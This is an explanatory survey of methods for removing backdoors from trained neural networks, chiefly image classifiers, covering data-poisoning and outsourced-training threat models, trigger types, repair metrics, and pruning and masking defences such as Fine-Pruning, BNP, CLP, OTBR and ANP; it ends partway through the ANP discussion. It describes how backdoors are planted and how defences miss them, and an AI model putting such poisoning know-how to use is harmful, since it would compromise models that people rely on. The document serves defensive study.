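# Removing backdoors from neural networks by pruning, masking, distillation and retraining: what each family of methods assumes and costs

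## What is a backdoor, and how are removal methods grouped?

A backdoor in a neural network is a behaviour that stays hidden until the input contains a particular pattern or change, called the trigger. The trigger makes the network give an answer that an attacker chose in advance, usually one fixed class, called the target class. The network otherwise behaves normally, so an ordinary accuracy test will not show that anything is wrong. Backdoors are a practical concern because many organisations download trained networks or pay someone else to train them. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, cite an industry survey in which 48.1% of participants used weights from third parties.

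Mitigation means removing the hidden behaviour from a trained model while keeping its normal performance. Wang, Yao and colleagues point out in *Neural Cleanse* that users often cannot discard the model and train a new one, because they may have only the infected model and some validation data, not the training data. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) read 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025 and found that images were the most common domain, with text receiving more attention from 2022 onward.

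### The stop sign that turns into a speed limit

The standard example comes from *BadNets*, in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a traffic-sign detector on a dataset of 8,612 images of US signs in three classes (stop, speed-limit and warning). They then trained further versions on poisoned data, in which some stop signs carried a picture about the size of a Post-it note and were labelled "speed limit". The picture was a yellow square in one version, a bomb in another and a flower in a third.

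The detector without a backdoor had an average accuracy of 90.0% over the three classes. On signs without the added picture, the backdoored versions scored 89.3% (yellow square), 90.2% (flower) and 87.1% (bomb). All three classified more than 90% of stop signs with the added picture as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. In the bomb version, accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, so a user who checked each class rather than only the average might have become suspicious.

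To see why this works, and what a defender can change afterwards, four terms are needed. *Weights* are the numbers that training adjusts: each unit of the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The output of a unit is its *activation*. For a whole layer, with activations a, weights w, fixed offsets b and the non-linear function φ, this reads

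a(layer i) = φ( w(i) · a(layer i − 1) + b(i) ).

In a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, a *channel* is one filter (a small block of weights that slides across the picture) together with the output it produces. The *loss* measures how far the network's predictions on the training examples are from their labels, and training changes the weights to reduce it.

The training loss does not distinguish correct labels from those an attacker planted. If enough training images pair a yellow square with the label "speed limit", weights that respond to the square lower the loss, just as weights that respond to a red octagon do, so the network learns both. In the last convolutional layer, Gu and colleagues found three groups of units that became active only when the trigger was present. This finding gave defenders their first idea, that if a backdoor has its own units, removing them might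 remove the backdoor.

### Who plants it

Researchers use two main threat models, which are assumptions about what the attacker controls. Under *data poisoning*, the attacker can only alter training data, and someone else trains the model in good faith. Even this limited access can be enough to plant a backdoor. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) assumed an attacker who knew neither the model nor the rest of the training data. In a training set of around 600,000 face images, about 50 poisoned ones were enough for the backdoor to work more than 90% of the time.

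Under *outsourced training*, the attacker runs the whole training process and hands over the finished weights. In Gu and colleagues' scenario, the customer tests the network on private validation images and rejects it if its accuracy is too low. A backdoored network passes this check because the validation images contain no trigger. Dunnett and colleagues assume outsourced training throughout their comparison of removal methods because it gives the attacker the most power. Their survey therefore excludes methods that need the poisoned training data.

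The *poisoning ratio* is the amount of poisoned data relative to clean data. Dunnett and colleagues test ratios of 1%, 5% and 10%. Most attacks give the poisoned examples a wrong label, as with the stop signs, but "clean-label" attacks keep the correct label, which makes the poison harder to spot by inspection.

### What a trigger can look like

The simplest trigger is a local patch. In the benchmark version of the BadNets attack, a small block of pixels, such as a white 3×3 square, replaces the pixels in one corner of the image. The block and its position are always the same.

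A blended trigger covers the whole image. The attacker overlays a second image, usually a picture of Hello Kitty, at low opacity, which changes almost every pixel slightly. The attack known in benchmarks as Blended comes from Chen and colleagues.

The third kind of trigger adds no content to the image. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) instead uses a slight warping of the image as the trigger. Each point in the new image takes its colour from a nearby point in the original, according to one warping field fixed in advance. The particular warp matters, because the backdoored networks still recognised the true class when Nguyen and Tran applied a random one.

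Finally, the pattern can change with each input. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, Nguyen and Tran (2020) describe a trigger computed from the image that carries it. A pattern made for one image should not work on another, and it mostly doesn't. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, their network still classified 88% of images correctly when they carried a pattern made for a different image.

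Dunnett and colleagues describe triggers by how much of the image they change (local or global), whether they stay the same across images (static or dynamic), and how they alter the image (by replacing pixels, adding to them, or warping). BadNets is local, static and replaces pixels. Blended is global, static and additive. The input-aware attack is dynamic and mostly local. SSBA, which also appears in many tests, combines a barely visible global change with a pattern computed separately for each image.

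WaNet is harder to classify. Dunnett and colleagues list it as dynamic, while *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a widely used toolkit and leaderboard for backdoor attacks and defences, lists it as both "sample-specific" and "static". Either "dynamic" or "static" is defensible, because the warping field never changes but its effect on the pixels depends on the image. That dependence matters more to a defender who searches for one pattern of pixels to add to every image, because there may be no such pattern.

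Triggers also differ from adversarial examples, which are small input changes computed to make a network err even though nobody has tampered with it. According to Wang and colleagues, an adversarial change normally works on only one image, while a trigger works on arbitrary images. They also note that a backdoor requires modifying the model, while an adversarial attack does not. The input-aware trigger weakens the first distinction, as Nguyen and Tran note. Some methods look for an unknown trigger by searching for input changes that flip a prediction. Ordinary networks have such changes too, so a successful search does not prove that the defender has found the backdoor.

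### What the defender has to work with

The defender usually has the model's weights and a small set of clean, correctly labelled examples, called the *mitigation set*. The defender has no triggered examples and normally does not know what the trigger looks like, which class it leads to, or whether the model has a backdoor at all. Abad and colleagues call this a "gray-box" position, between full access to everything and access to only the model's outputs.

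The size of the mitigation set varies a good deal between papers. Dunnett and colleagues test 2, 10 and 100 images per class, which on CIFAR-10 comes to 20, 100 and 1,000 images. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, describe 5% of the training data as the standard budget, which on CIFAR-10 would be 2,500 images. A method that works well with 2,500 images may have too little data with 20. Abad and colleagues consider it more realistic to assume new images of the same kind as the training data, because people who download a public model seldom have any of the data it was trained on.

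Some methods depart from the standard position. CLP, a pruning method, needs no data. BCU, a distillation method, can use unlabelled images, even from a different collection. MESA and BAERASER, by contrast, assume that the defender already knows the target class and the rough size and position of the trigger, so Dunnett and colleagues left them out of their benchmark.

Without triggered examples, a defender can set aside a few clean images to measure whether the repair has damaged the model, but cannot measure whether it has removed the backdoor. Researchers can measure both because they planted the backdoor themselves, which makes it tempting to tune a method with information that nobody would have in practice. In the BackdoorBench runs that Xu and colleagues examine, for instance, the setting that controls how much one method (ANP) prunes is chosen using the attack's success on the test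 set, which a real defender would not know.

### How researchers score a repair

Three measurements appear throughout the literature, under varying names.

*Clean accuracy* is the share of trigger-free test images that the model classifies correctly.

*Attack success rate* is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the target class, excluding images that truly belong to that class. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead defines it over the whole test set. With ten equally common classes, a tenth of the test images belong to the target class, so under this definition a model with no backdoor would score nearly 10% by classifying them correctly. Papers that use different definitions therefore cannot be compared at low values, which are the values a good defence should reach.

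*Recovery accuracy* is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to their true class. It accounts for errors that the attack success rate does not count. Suppose that after a repair, the detector classifies the stickered stop sign as a warning sign instead of a speed limit. The attack success rate falls to zero, but the car still does not stop. When measured on the same images, the two rates can add up to much less than 100%, but not to more.

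Papers report some of these measurements more often than others. In the survey by Abad and colleagues, about 65% of papers at AI conferences and 80% at security conferences gave an attack success rate, but only 48% and 39% gave clean accuracy. Part of this gap is harmless, because the survey includes methods that only detect backdoors and have no repaired model to test. Omitting recovery accuracy is harder to justify, yet of the eighteen removal methods that Dunnett and colleagues review, only SAU was evaluated on it in its original paper.

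To compare models that start from different levels, Dunnett and colleagues divide by the accuracy before the repair. This gives two ratios:

accuracy reduction ratio = (clean accuracy before − clean accuracy after) / clean accuracy before

recovery difference ratio = (clean accuracy before − recovery accuracy after) / clean accuracy before

Both ratios are ideally zero. In an invented example, clean accuracy falls from 93% to 91% and recovery accuracy ends at 70%. The accuracy reduction ratio is 2/93, or about 2.2%, and the recovery difference ratio is 23/93, or about 24.7%. The repaired model has lost very little accuracy on clean images, but its accuracy on triggered images is about a quarter lower than the original model's accuracy on clean images. If the attack success rate were 4%, the model would assign the remaining 26% of triggered images to classes that are neither correct nor the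 attacker's choice.

Dividing by the starting accuracy matters for harder tasks. A loss of two points from a starting accuracy of 55% gives a ratio of 3.6%, compared with 2.2% in the example above. The ratio is negative when the model is more accurate after the repair than before it.

Xu and colleagues show why a negative value needs careful interpretation. Both ratios measure change from the poisoned model, whose accuracy may be low for reasons unrelated to the defence, such as an unsuitable training schedule. Further training then raises its accuracy, and the defence itself appears beneficial. They therefore apply the same defence to a *never-poisoned twin*, a model trained by the same recipe but with each poisoned example replaced by its unaltered original. (BackdoorBench does not accept a poisoning ratio of zero, so there the twin's training data contains at most ten poisoned images,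 too few to install a working backdoor in the cases they accept.) If the method in the invented example also lowered the twin's accuracy by 1.5 points, most of the two-point drop could have come from the method's effect on any model, with or without a backdoor.

### Seven families in two groups

Dunnett and colleagues group their eighteen methods by what the defender does to the model. *Pruning* methods cut, weaken or block part of the network and leave the remaining weights mostly unchanged. *Fine-tuning* methods continue training the model, so any weight may change.

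Within pruning, *score-based* methods (Dunnett and colleagues call them metric-based) compute a score for each channel and remove the channels whose scores stand out. *Masking* methods learn a multiplier between 0 and 1 for each channel, where 0 switches the channel off; the set of multipliers is the mask. *Additive* methods keep the channels and add something that limits or filters their output.

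Within fine-tuning, *traditional* methods train the model further on the mitigation set but alter the usual procedure in some way. *Distillation* trains a student model to copy the outputs or internal signals of a teacher model. *Synthesis-unlearning* first computes a surrogate trigger, an input change that stands in for the attacker's trigger, and then trains the model to ignore it. *Adversarial training* alternates between finding harmful input changes and training the model to withstand them.

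Each family rests on a guess about something the defender cannot see. The table gives that guess in its plainest form.

| Family | Example methods | What it presumes about the backdoor's location and the trigger's form |
|---|---|---|
| **Pruning** | | |
| Score-based | Fine-pruning, BNP, CLP | The backdoor sits in a minority of channels that look unusual by some measure; the trigger may take any form. |
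| Masking | ANP, AWM, RNP | The backdoor sits in channels that can go without much harm to clean images; only AWM models a trigger, as one bounded change shared by all images. |
| Additive | MM-BD, NPD | The backdoor's signal passes through activations that a cap or filter can stop; MM-BD expects very large activations, NPD a small change specific to each image. |
| **Fine-tuning** | | |
| Traditional | FST, FT-SAM | The backdoor may sit anywhere, but training on clean images can move the weights far enough to lose it; the trigger may take any form. |
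| Distillation | NAD, BCU | The student can copy the normal skill from clean inputs without copying the backdoor; the trigger may take any form. |
| Synthesis-unlearning | Neural Cleanse, MESA, BAERASER | The backdoor may sit anywhere; the trigger is a compact pattern that one search can recover and that works across images. |
| Adversarial training | PBE, i-BAU, SAU | The backdoor may sit anywhere; small input changes affect the model much as the real trigger does. |

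Nearly every method in the table makes some assumption about the backdoor or its trigger. Methods that assume nothing about the trigger tend to need a backdoor that is distinct from the rest of the network, or one that training on clean data can remove. Methods that target the backdoor directly, wherever it is in the network, need some idea of what the trigger looks like.

The size of the change needs a mathematical limit, because without one a change could turn any image into any other. Neural Cleanse, MESA and BAERASER limit the sum of the absolute changes (the ℓ1 norm), which favours solutions that alter few pixels. NPD, PBE, i-BAU and SAU limit the square root of the sum of squares (the ℓ2 norm), which penalises faint changes spread over the whole picture less. In principle, the ℓ1 norm suits a patch like that of BadNets, and the ℓ2 norm suits a blended image. The methods also differ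 in whether one change must serve for all images, as in Neural Cleanse and i-BAU, or each image gets its own, as in NPD, PBE and SAU. A shared change is poorly suited to the input-aware attack, whose trigger does not carry over from one image to the next.

### Where the grouping is loose

Neural Cleanse is the clearest example of a method that doesn't fit into one group. Dunnett and colleagues place it with the synthesis-unlearning methods, under fine-tuning, because it rebuilds a trigger. But the version they describe uses the rebuilt trigger to find the units that react to it most strongly, then prunes them. They also call it a pruning method in a note to their table and again when they present their results. Wu and colleagues file it under tuning. The confusion comes from the original paper, in which Wang and colleagues offer two repairs, pruning and unlearning, as well as a filter that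 blocks suspicious inputs. When a benchmark reports a result for "Neural Cleanse", it is worth checking which of these was run.

Some methods also use surrogate triggers even though their family names don't suggest it. Eight of the eighteen methods model the trigger in some way, including two in the pruning group, AWM and NPD. AWM looks for one input change that harms the model's predictions on all the clean images, then learns a mask that makes the model withstand it. i-BAU does something similar but adjusts the weights themselves. Although the two methods belong to different families, both will train the model against the wrong thing if the search finds the wrong sort of change.

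The groups overlap in other ways. Fine-pruning prunes first and then fine-tunes to regain lost accuracy. ANP and FT-SAM both search for the small disturbance of the weights that would do the most damage, but ANP uses it to choose channels and FT-SAM uses it to guide further training. FST and BCU both begin by replacing some of the weights with new random values, though FST is classed as traditional fine-tuning and BCU as distillation. MM-BD caps each channel's activation and removes nothing. Dunnett and colleagues acknowledge that they place the additive methods under pruning only "loosely".

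Wu and colleagues instead group defences by when the defender steps in: before training, during it, after it, or while the model is processing queries. They divide after-training methods into those that modify the network's structure and those that tune its weights, which is close to the division between pruning and fine-tuning. Abbasi and colleagues classify attacks and defences under the same headings, such as the type of trigger and the point at which the backdoor enters, so that readers can match defences to attacks.

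Abad and colleagues also sort by stage, and nearly 60% of the defences they surveyed come after training. They then sort defences by whether they operate on the input, the features (the network's internal activations) or the parameters (its weights). Under this scheme, Neural Cleanse is an input-space method, NAD a feature-space method and i-BAU a parameter-space method. The scheme is useful for choosing among defences of every kind, including those that screen data or inspect incoming queries, but it is less helpful for removal alone. All the methods in the table above would share a single stage, and the choice of space is often arbitrary. For example, fine-pruning measures activations to decide which filters to delete, and i-BAU searches among inputs to change weights.

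## Can the backdoor be found by scoring each channel?

Score-based pruning assumes that a few channels carry the backdoor and that a simple statistic can identify them. If so, removal is easy, because the defender only has to set those channels' weights to zero.

Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, turned the idea of a backdoor channel into a definition. They take triggered images with their true labels, measure the network's loss, remove one channel and measure the loss again:

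backdoor sensitivity = loss with the channel − loss without it

A channel counts as a backdoor channel if this difference exceeds a chosen threshold. Zheng and colleagues assume that every infected network has at least one such channel, and point out that every pruning defence depends on this assumption. The defender has no triggered images, so each method needs a substitute score.

### Cutting the quiet channels

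Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, used the average activation of each channel on clean images. They reasoned that a network can learn a backdoor without losing accuracy only if it has spare capacity. The backdoor should then occupy channels that normal images leave idle, as in the traffic-sign network of Gu and colleagues. The method has four steps:

1. Run clean images through the network and record the average activation of each channel in the last convolutional layer.
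2. Remove the channel with the lowest average and measure accuracy on validation images.
3. Repeat until that accuracy falls below a limit set in advance.
4. Fine-tune what remains on clean images.

Liu and colleagues observed roughly three phases of pruning. The first cuts remove channels that respond to nothing, so neither clean accuracy nor the attack success rate changes. The next cuts remove channels that respond only to the trigger, and the attack success rate falls. After that, pruning reaches channels the network uses for clean images, clean accuracy drops, and the procedure stops.

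They tested this on a face recogniser with a pair of sunglasses as the trigger, a spoken-digit recogniser with a noise pattern, and a traffic-sign detector with a Post-it note meant to cause any misclassification. The backdoors failed only after pruning removed 68% to 82% of the layer's channels. When they stopped pruning at a 4% loss of clean accuracy, the attack success rate had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

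Liu and colleagues then tested networks in which clean and triggered images activate the same channels, and pruning alone failed. In the face recogniser, clean accuracy had fallen below 23% by the time the attack weakened. In the speech recogniser, pruning enough to lower the attack's success rate to 13% reduced accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% in the networks tested earlier.

The fine-tuning step is meant to cover this case. Training changes a channel's weights only if a training image activates that channel, so fine-tuning on clean images leaves idle channels unchanged but alters shared ones. The table gives attack success rates for both kinds of network.

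| Network | Where the backdoor sits | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Separate channels | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | Shared channels | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | Separate channels | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Speech | Shared channels | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Separate channels | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | Shared channels | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

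Clean accuracy never fell by more than 0.2 points under the combined method. The speech and traffic-sign results fit the explanation fairly well, but the face results don't. Fine-tuning alone completely removed the face backdoor even when it was in separate channels, which fine-tuning on clean images should not have changed.

The score performed worse in later tests. Li, Yu and Yi (2024), in *Rethinking Pruning for Backdoor Mitigation*, tested Fine-Pruning against six attacks using 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, and attack success rates remained between 25% and 76%. They also found that it had removed 88 low-activation channels from the last convolutional layer of one network, none of which was a potential backdoor channel.

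*Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that triggered images sharply raise the largest activation in the last convolutional layer, and proposes removing the most strongly activated units instead of the least active ones. When Zheng and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, it cut the success rate of a BadNets variant in which the trigger shifts every class to the next one from 94% to 7%. The success rate of the ordinary BadNets attack, which has a single target class, stayed at 100%.

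### Comparing stored statistics with clean ones

Batch-normalisation pruning (BNP), also from Zheng and colleagues, uses statistics that many networks store in their batch-normalisation layers. During training, these layers shift and rescale each channel using the mean and variance of the current batch of images, and they store a running average of both for later use. If some of the training images carried a trigger, the stored averages come from a mixture of clean and triggered images.

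Zheng and colleagues compared channel values before the non-linear function. In most channels, clean and triggered images produced nearly the same bell curve, but in backdoor channels they produced two separate humps. The mean and variance that a backdoor channel stores from training on both kinds of image should therefore differ from those computed on clean images alone.

BNP measures the disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Let μ and σ² be a channel's mean and variance on the mitigation set, and m and s² the stored mean and variance. If both distributions are normal, the score is

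KL = ln(s/σ) + (σ² + (μ − m)²) / (2s²) − 1/2.

In an invented example, a channel's values have mean 0 and variance 1 on clean images, and mean 3 and variance 1 on triggered images. If 10% of the training images carried the trigger, the stored mean is 0.3, the stored variance is 1.81, and the score is about 0.098. If only 1% did, the stored mean is 0.03, the stored variance is 1.09, and the score is about 0.002. The second score is about 45 times smaller, even though the channel reacts to the trigger just as strongly in both cases. With clean statistics estimated from only a handful of images, random error could easily hide such a small difference between the stored and clean values.

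The published results are strong at a poisoning ratio of 10%. On ResNet-18 (a common image network), with 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, BNP reduced the success rates of all seven attacks to about 7% or lower while lowering clean accuracy by less than one point. It took 0.39 seconds, compared with 12 seconds for ordinary fine-tuning. Ten clean images were enough against BadNets, Blended and a clean-label attack. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, BNP reduced the success rates of six of the seven attacks to below 2%. Refool, whose trigger imitates a reflection in glass, still had a success rate of 24%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that clean and triggered values lie closer together under that attack.

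Dunnett and colleagues are more cautious about why BNP works. They note that the BNP paper illustrates the mismatch in stored statistics with a single filter and does not give the distribution of scores across all layers. That leaves little evidence that the score separates channels cleanly in every layer. BNP also cannot score channels in a network without batch normalisation, because there are no stored statistics to compare.

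### Measuring how strongly a filter could react

Channel Lipschitz pruning (CLP) needs no images at all. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, start from the fact that a small trigger changes the network's answer completely. Some channels must therefore turn a small change in the input into a large change in their output. The *Lipschitz constant* of a function g is the smallest number L that satisfies

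‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs x and x′. It is the worst-case amplification.

When a layer multiplies its input by a matrix, L is the matrix's largest singular value, which is the greatest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. For a channel deep in the network, Zheng and colleagues bound L by multiplying the channel's own largest singular value by those of all the earlier layers. The earlier layers contribute the same factor to every channel in a layer, so comparing channels within a layer requires only their own largest singular values.

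CLP merges each filter with the batch normalisation that follows it and rearranges the weights into a matrix with one row per input channel and one column per position in the filter. It then computes the matrix's largest singular value and removes the channels whose value exceeds a threshold for their layer. For a convolution, this value is only an approximation, which CLP uses because the exact calculation is slow and takes a lot of memory.

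On CIFAR-10, CLP reduced the average success rate of seven attacks from 98.7% to 2.8%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.0% to 93.4%. On Tiny ImageNet, the attack success rate fell from 97.5% to 1.9%, and accuracy fell by one point. The procedure took 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor.

These results have not carried over reliably. Li and colleagues obtained an almost identical average of 2.7% on CIFAR-10, but they used the same architecture and adjusted the settings for each attack. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks through Gradient-Based Model Pruning*, kept the default settings and used a related network, PreAct-ResNet18. BadNets succeeded 94.8% of the time before CLP and 95.2% after it. They suspect that the assumptions behind CLP do not hold for every architecture. The original paper also hints at this, since the best threshold for VGG-16 was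 about three times the default and did not work elsewhere. A defender with no data cannot check which threshold suits their model.

### What the scores try to approximate

To test their score, Zheng and colleagues needed to know how much each channel really reacts to a trigger. They defined the *trigger activation change* (TAC) of a channel k as the average distance between its outputs for the same image without and with the trigger:

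TAC(k) = average over images x of ‖F_k(x) − F_k(x with trigger)‖

Here F_k is the part of the network from the input to the output of channel k. Calculating TAC requires the trigger, so it is useful for research but not for defence. All three scores can be read as attempts to estimate TAC. A channel that is idle on clean images but active on triggered ones has a high TAC, and so does a channel whose values have a distribution with two peaks.

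Zheng and colleagues found that TAC correlated strongly with the Lipschitz score in a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor. Some layers contained a few channels with extremely high TAC, and most of these also had unusually high Lipschitz scores.

Dunnett and colleagues point out that, in the same plot, most filters respond to the trigger to some degree and do not form two distinct clusters. A strong correlation therefore shows that the Lipschitz score ranks channels sensibly, but not that there is a natural cutoff for pruning. They conclude that pruning may not be the most effective strategy.

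TAC also measures only how much the trigger changes a channel's output, and later layers may make little use of that output. Li and colleagues therefore measured how removing each channel affects the loss on clean images and the loss on triggered ones. In a backdoored ResNet-18, removing some channels harmed both normal classification and the backdoor. CLP cut 33 channels from the last convolutional layer of one such network. Many were potential backdoor channels, but some mattered only for clean images.

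### Where the cut-off falls

BNP and CLP both cut every channel whose score exceeds its layer's mean score by more than u standard deviations. On CIFAR-10, u is 3 for both methods. On Tiny ImageNet, it is 4 for BNP and 5 for CLP.

Suppose that in a layer of 64 channels, 62 score 1 and the two backdoor channels score 5. The mean is 1.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.70, so the threshold is 1.125 + 3 × 0.70, or about 3.2, and the rule cuts both backdoor channels.

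If the backdoor instead occupies eight channels, which again score 5, the mean rises to 1.5 and the standard deviation to about 1.32. This puts the threshold at about 5.5. The rule cuts nothing, although the backdoor channels score five times as high as the others, because their high scores also raise the threshold.

The limit follows from a short calculation. Let a share p of the channels have the high score b and the rest the low score a. Then

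mean = a + p(b − a)

standard deviation = (b − a) · √(p(1 − p)).

The rule cuts the high-scoring channels if b exceeds the mean plus u standard deviations. Subtracting a from both sides and dividing by (b − a) gives

1 − p > u · √(p(1 − p)), which simplifies to p < 1 / (1 + u²).

With u = 3, the rule works only if the outliers make up less than 10% of the layer, or at most six channels out of 64. This limit doesn't depend on the size of the gap, so a score of 500 would not help. A stricter threshold lowers the limit, to 5.9% for u = 4 and 3.8% for u = 5. At u = 9, roughly the value that suited VGG-16, the rule can't remove any channel from a 64-channel layer, because a single outlier is 1.6% of the layer and already exceeds the limit.

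Real scores vary even among ordinary channels, which increases the standard deviation and makes equally high outliers harder to catch. The rule can also remove clean channels. If the scores in a clean layer followed a bell curve, about one channel in 740 would lie above the threshold by chance.

Fine-Pruning avoids the threshold by ranking channels and watching validation accuracy, but the backdoor may still be there when accuracy starts to fall.

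### Scores from unlearning

Some newer methods compute scores by training the network, or starting to train it, in a direction that exposes the backdoor. In Dunnett and colleagues' method, the defender computes the gradient of the loss on triggered images paired with their correct labels. This gradient measures how much a small change in each weight would alter the loss. Each filter's score is the average absolute gradient over its weights, and a high score suggests that the filter contributes a lot to the wrong answers.

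The method removes the highest-scoring filter, then recomputes all the scores before removing another, so each new score reflects the earlier removals. It stops when clean accuracy falls below a limit or the loss on triggered validation images stops improving. Finally, it fine-tunes the network on clean and triggered images, all with correct labels.

Dunnett and colleagues' method needs triggered images, which may be hard to get. They assume that another method has already reconstructed the attacker's trigger faithfully, and they acknowledge that theirs does not apply where this is impossible. Even with the reconstructed trigger, results on CIFAR-10 were mixed. For PreAct-ResNet18, the Blended attack's success rate fell from 99.7% to 32% with two clean images per class, 8% with ten and 3% with 100. The success rate of BPP, an attack that reduces the number of colour levels in the image, stayed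 between 38% and 48% with all three amounts of clean data. Recovery accuracy for Blended with 100 images per class was only 72%, so about a quarter of the triggered images still received a wrong label other than the attacker's.

Another group of scores measures how far weights move, which requires no triggered images. The defender trains the network to raise its loss on clean images, then adds up the absolute changes in each channel's weights. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024) reports that channels that change a lot during this clean unlearning also tend to change a lot when the network unlearns poisoned images. The defender can therefore rank channels using clean images, without the poisoned images needed to compute the other ranking. The method resets the suspicious weights and fine-tunes the network while limiting the size of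 the gradients, since ordinary fine-tuning can bring the backdoor back.

*Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* (2024) applies a weight-change score to the final classifier layer and bases its cut-off on the median absolute deviation (the typical distance from the median). In one example, two units reached 23.2 and 12.4, against a cut-off of 3.5. A few extreme scores hardly move a median, so the 10% limit doesn't apply to this rule. This matters in small layers, because the mean-plus-three rule could never flag any of the ten output units in a ten-class classifier.

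### Pruning without data, then merging

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models*, found that even the clean images are unnecessary. Their method, OTBR, unlearns on random noise with random labels, and the resulting weight changes still correlate with those from unlearning on poisoned images. OTBR then removes a fixed share of the channels, starting with those whose weights changed most.

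Pruning of this kind costs a lot of accuracy, and without data the defender can't fine-tune to regain it. OTBR instead merges the pruned network with the original. It first matches their channels by optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another, where the cost here is the distance between the channels' weights. This moves weights from the surviving channels into the gaps that pruning left. OTBR then averages the two networks:

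repaired weights = λ · (matched pruned weights) + (1 − λ) · (original weights)

Lin and colleagues tested the stages separately on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate. The LF attack adds a fixed, low-frequency pattern to the whole image.

| Attack | Before repair | Pruning only | Averaging without matching | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.3% / 95.0% | 85.0% / 1.6% | 91.3% / 81.1% | 90.1% / 1.1% |
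| Blended | 93.5% / 99.9% | 69.1% / 4.7% | 92.1% / 16.8% | 92.0% / 1.6% |
| LF | 93.2% / 99.3% | 54.2% / 0.8% | 91.0% / 60.4% | 87.7% / 9.7% |
| SSBA | 92.9% / 97.9% | 40.6% / 0.0% | 89.8% / 40.6% | 85.3% / 9.5% |

Across three datasets, OTBR succeeded in all 16 combinations of attack and dataset, while CLP, the only other method that ran without data, succeeded in two. Lin and colleagues counted a repair as a success if the attack's success rate fell below 20% and clean accuracy dropped by less than ten points. This standard is generous, since the loss of more than seven points on SSBA still counts as a success. They did not report recovery accuracy.

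The "pruning only" column is the most direct test of the original presumption. Removing the channels chosen by the score disabled all four attacks, so the score did find channels that the backdoor needed. But for SSBA, removing them also eliminated more than half of the network's normal accuracy. Some of that loss may come from removing a fixed share of channels, regardless of how few the backdoor uses. The rest would be consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that some channels serve both the backdoor and the network's normal task. They also note that the effect of removing several channels together is not the sum of their individual effects, so even an accurate score for each channel may not identify the best set to remove. This is a reason to learn a mask over all the channels together.

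## What does a learned mask add to scoring?

Score-based pruning mostly evaluates channels one at a time, while mask learning adjusts all the multipliers together. It computes each update on the network with the current mask applied, so whether it keeps a channel depends on which others remain.

Like scoring methods, masking methods assume that backdoor channels can be separated from the rest. Scoring methods measure the network as it is, whereas masking methods first disturb the network and then fit the mask to how its behavior changes. The disturbance is necessary because a backdoored network already classifies clean images well, so clean images alone give little reason to switch off any channel.

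### Disturbing the weights

In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) multiplied each channel's weights by 1 + δ and its offset by 1 + ξ. They then searched within a limit ε for the values of δ and ξ that most increased the loss on clean images, which carry no trigger. Backdoored networks misclassified more of these images than a clean network did at the same limit, mostly as the attacker's target class.

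The explanation assumes that a backdoor channel is inactive on clean images. Suppose such a channel receives −2 from its weighted inputs and +1.5 from its offset. The sum is −0.5, which the usual non-linear function turns into 0. With ε = 0.4, the search can multiply the weights by 0.6 and the offset by 1.4. The sum becomes −1.2 + 2.1 = 0.9, and the channel now pushes a clean image towards the target class.

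Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) learns a mask m that keeps the network accurate both with and without this disturbance:

minimise over m: α · loss(m·w, b) + (1 − α) · max over δ, ξ of loss((m + δ)·w, (1 + ξ)·b)

Here w stands for the weights, b for the offsets, and α sets the balance between the two goals. Lowering a channel's multiplier limits how far the disturbance can drive it. The procedure has five steps:

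1. Set every multiplier to 1.
2. Take a batch of clean images, start from random values of δ and ξ, and move them one step in the direction that raises the loss, without exceeding ε.
3. Adjust the mask slightly to lower the combined loss, keeping every multiplier between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 (2,000 times in the main experiments).
5. Set multipliers below 0.2 to 0 and all others to 1.

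The last step makes the mask binary, so each channel is either on or off. Batch normalisation can cancel a change in a channel's weights, so in networks that use it, ANP disturbs and masks the normalisation layer's scale and shift values instead.

With 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, ANP reduced the success rates of five of six attacks to below 1% and the sixth to 4%. Clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points on average. When Wu and Wang removed the disturbance and trained the mask on clean loss alone, no multiplier came near 0 and the attack kept working throughout training.

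The observation behind the method rests on narrower evidence, from three backdoored networks and two clean ones, all ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10. One of the clean networks was a control for class imbalance. BadNets relabels images as the target class, which enlarges that class and might alone have biased the errors. The control was trained on similarly unbalanced data and was about as robust as the ordinary clean network, so the imbalance does not explain the result.

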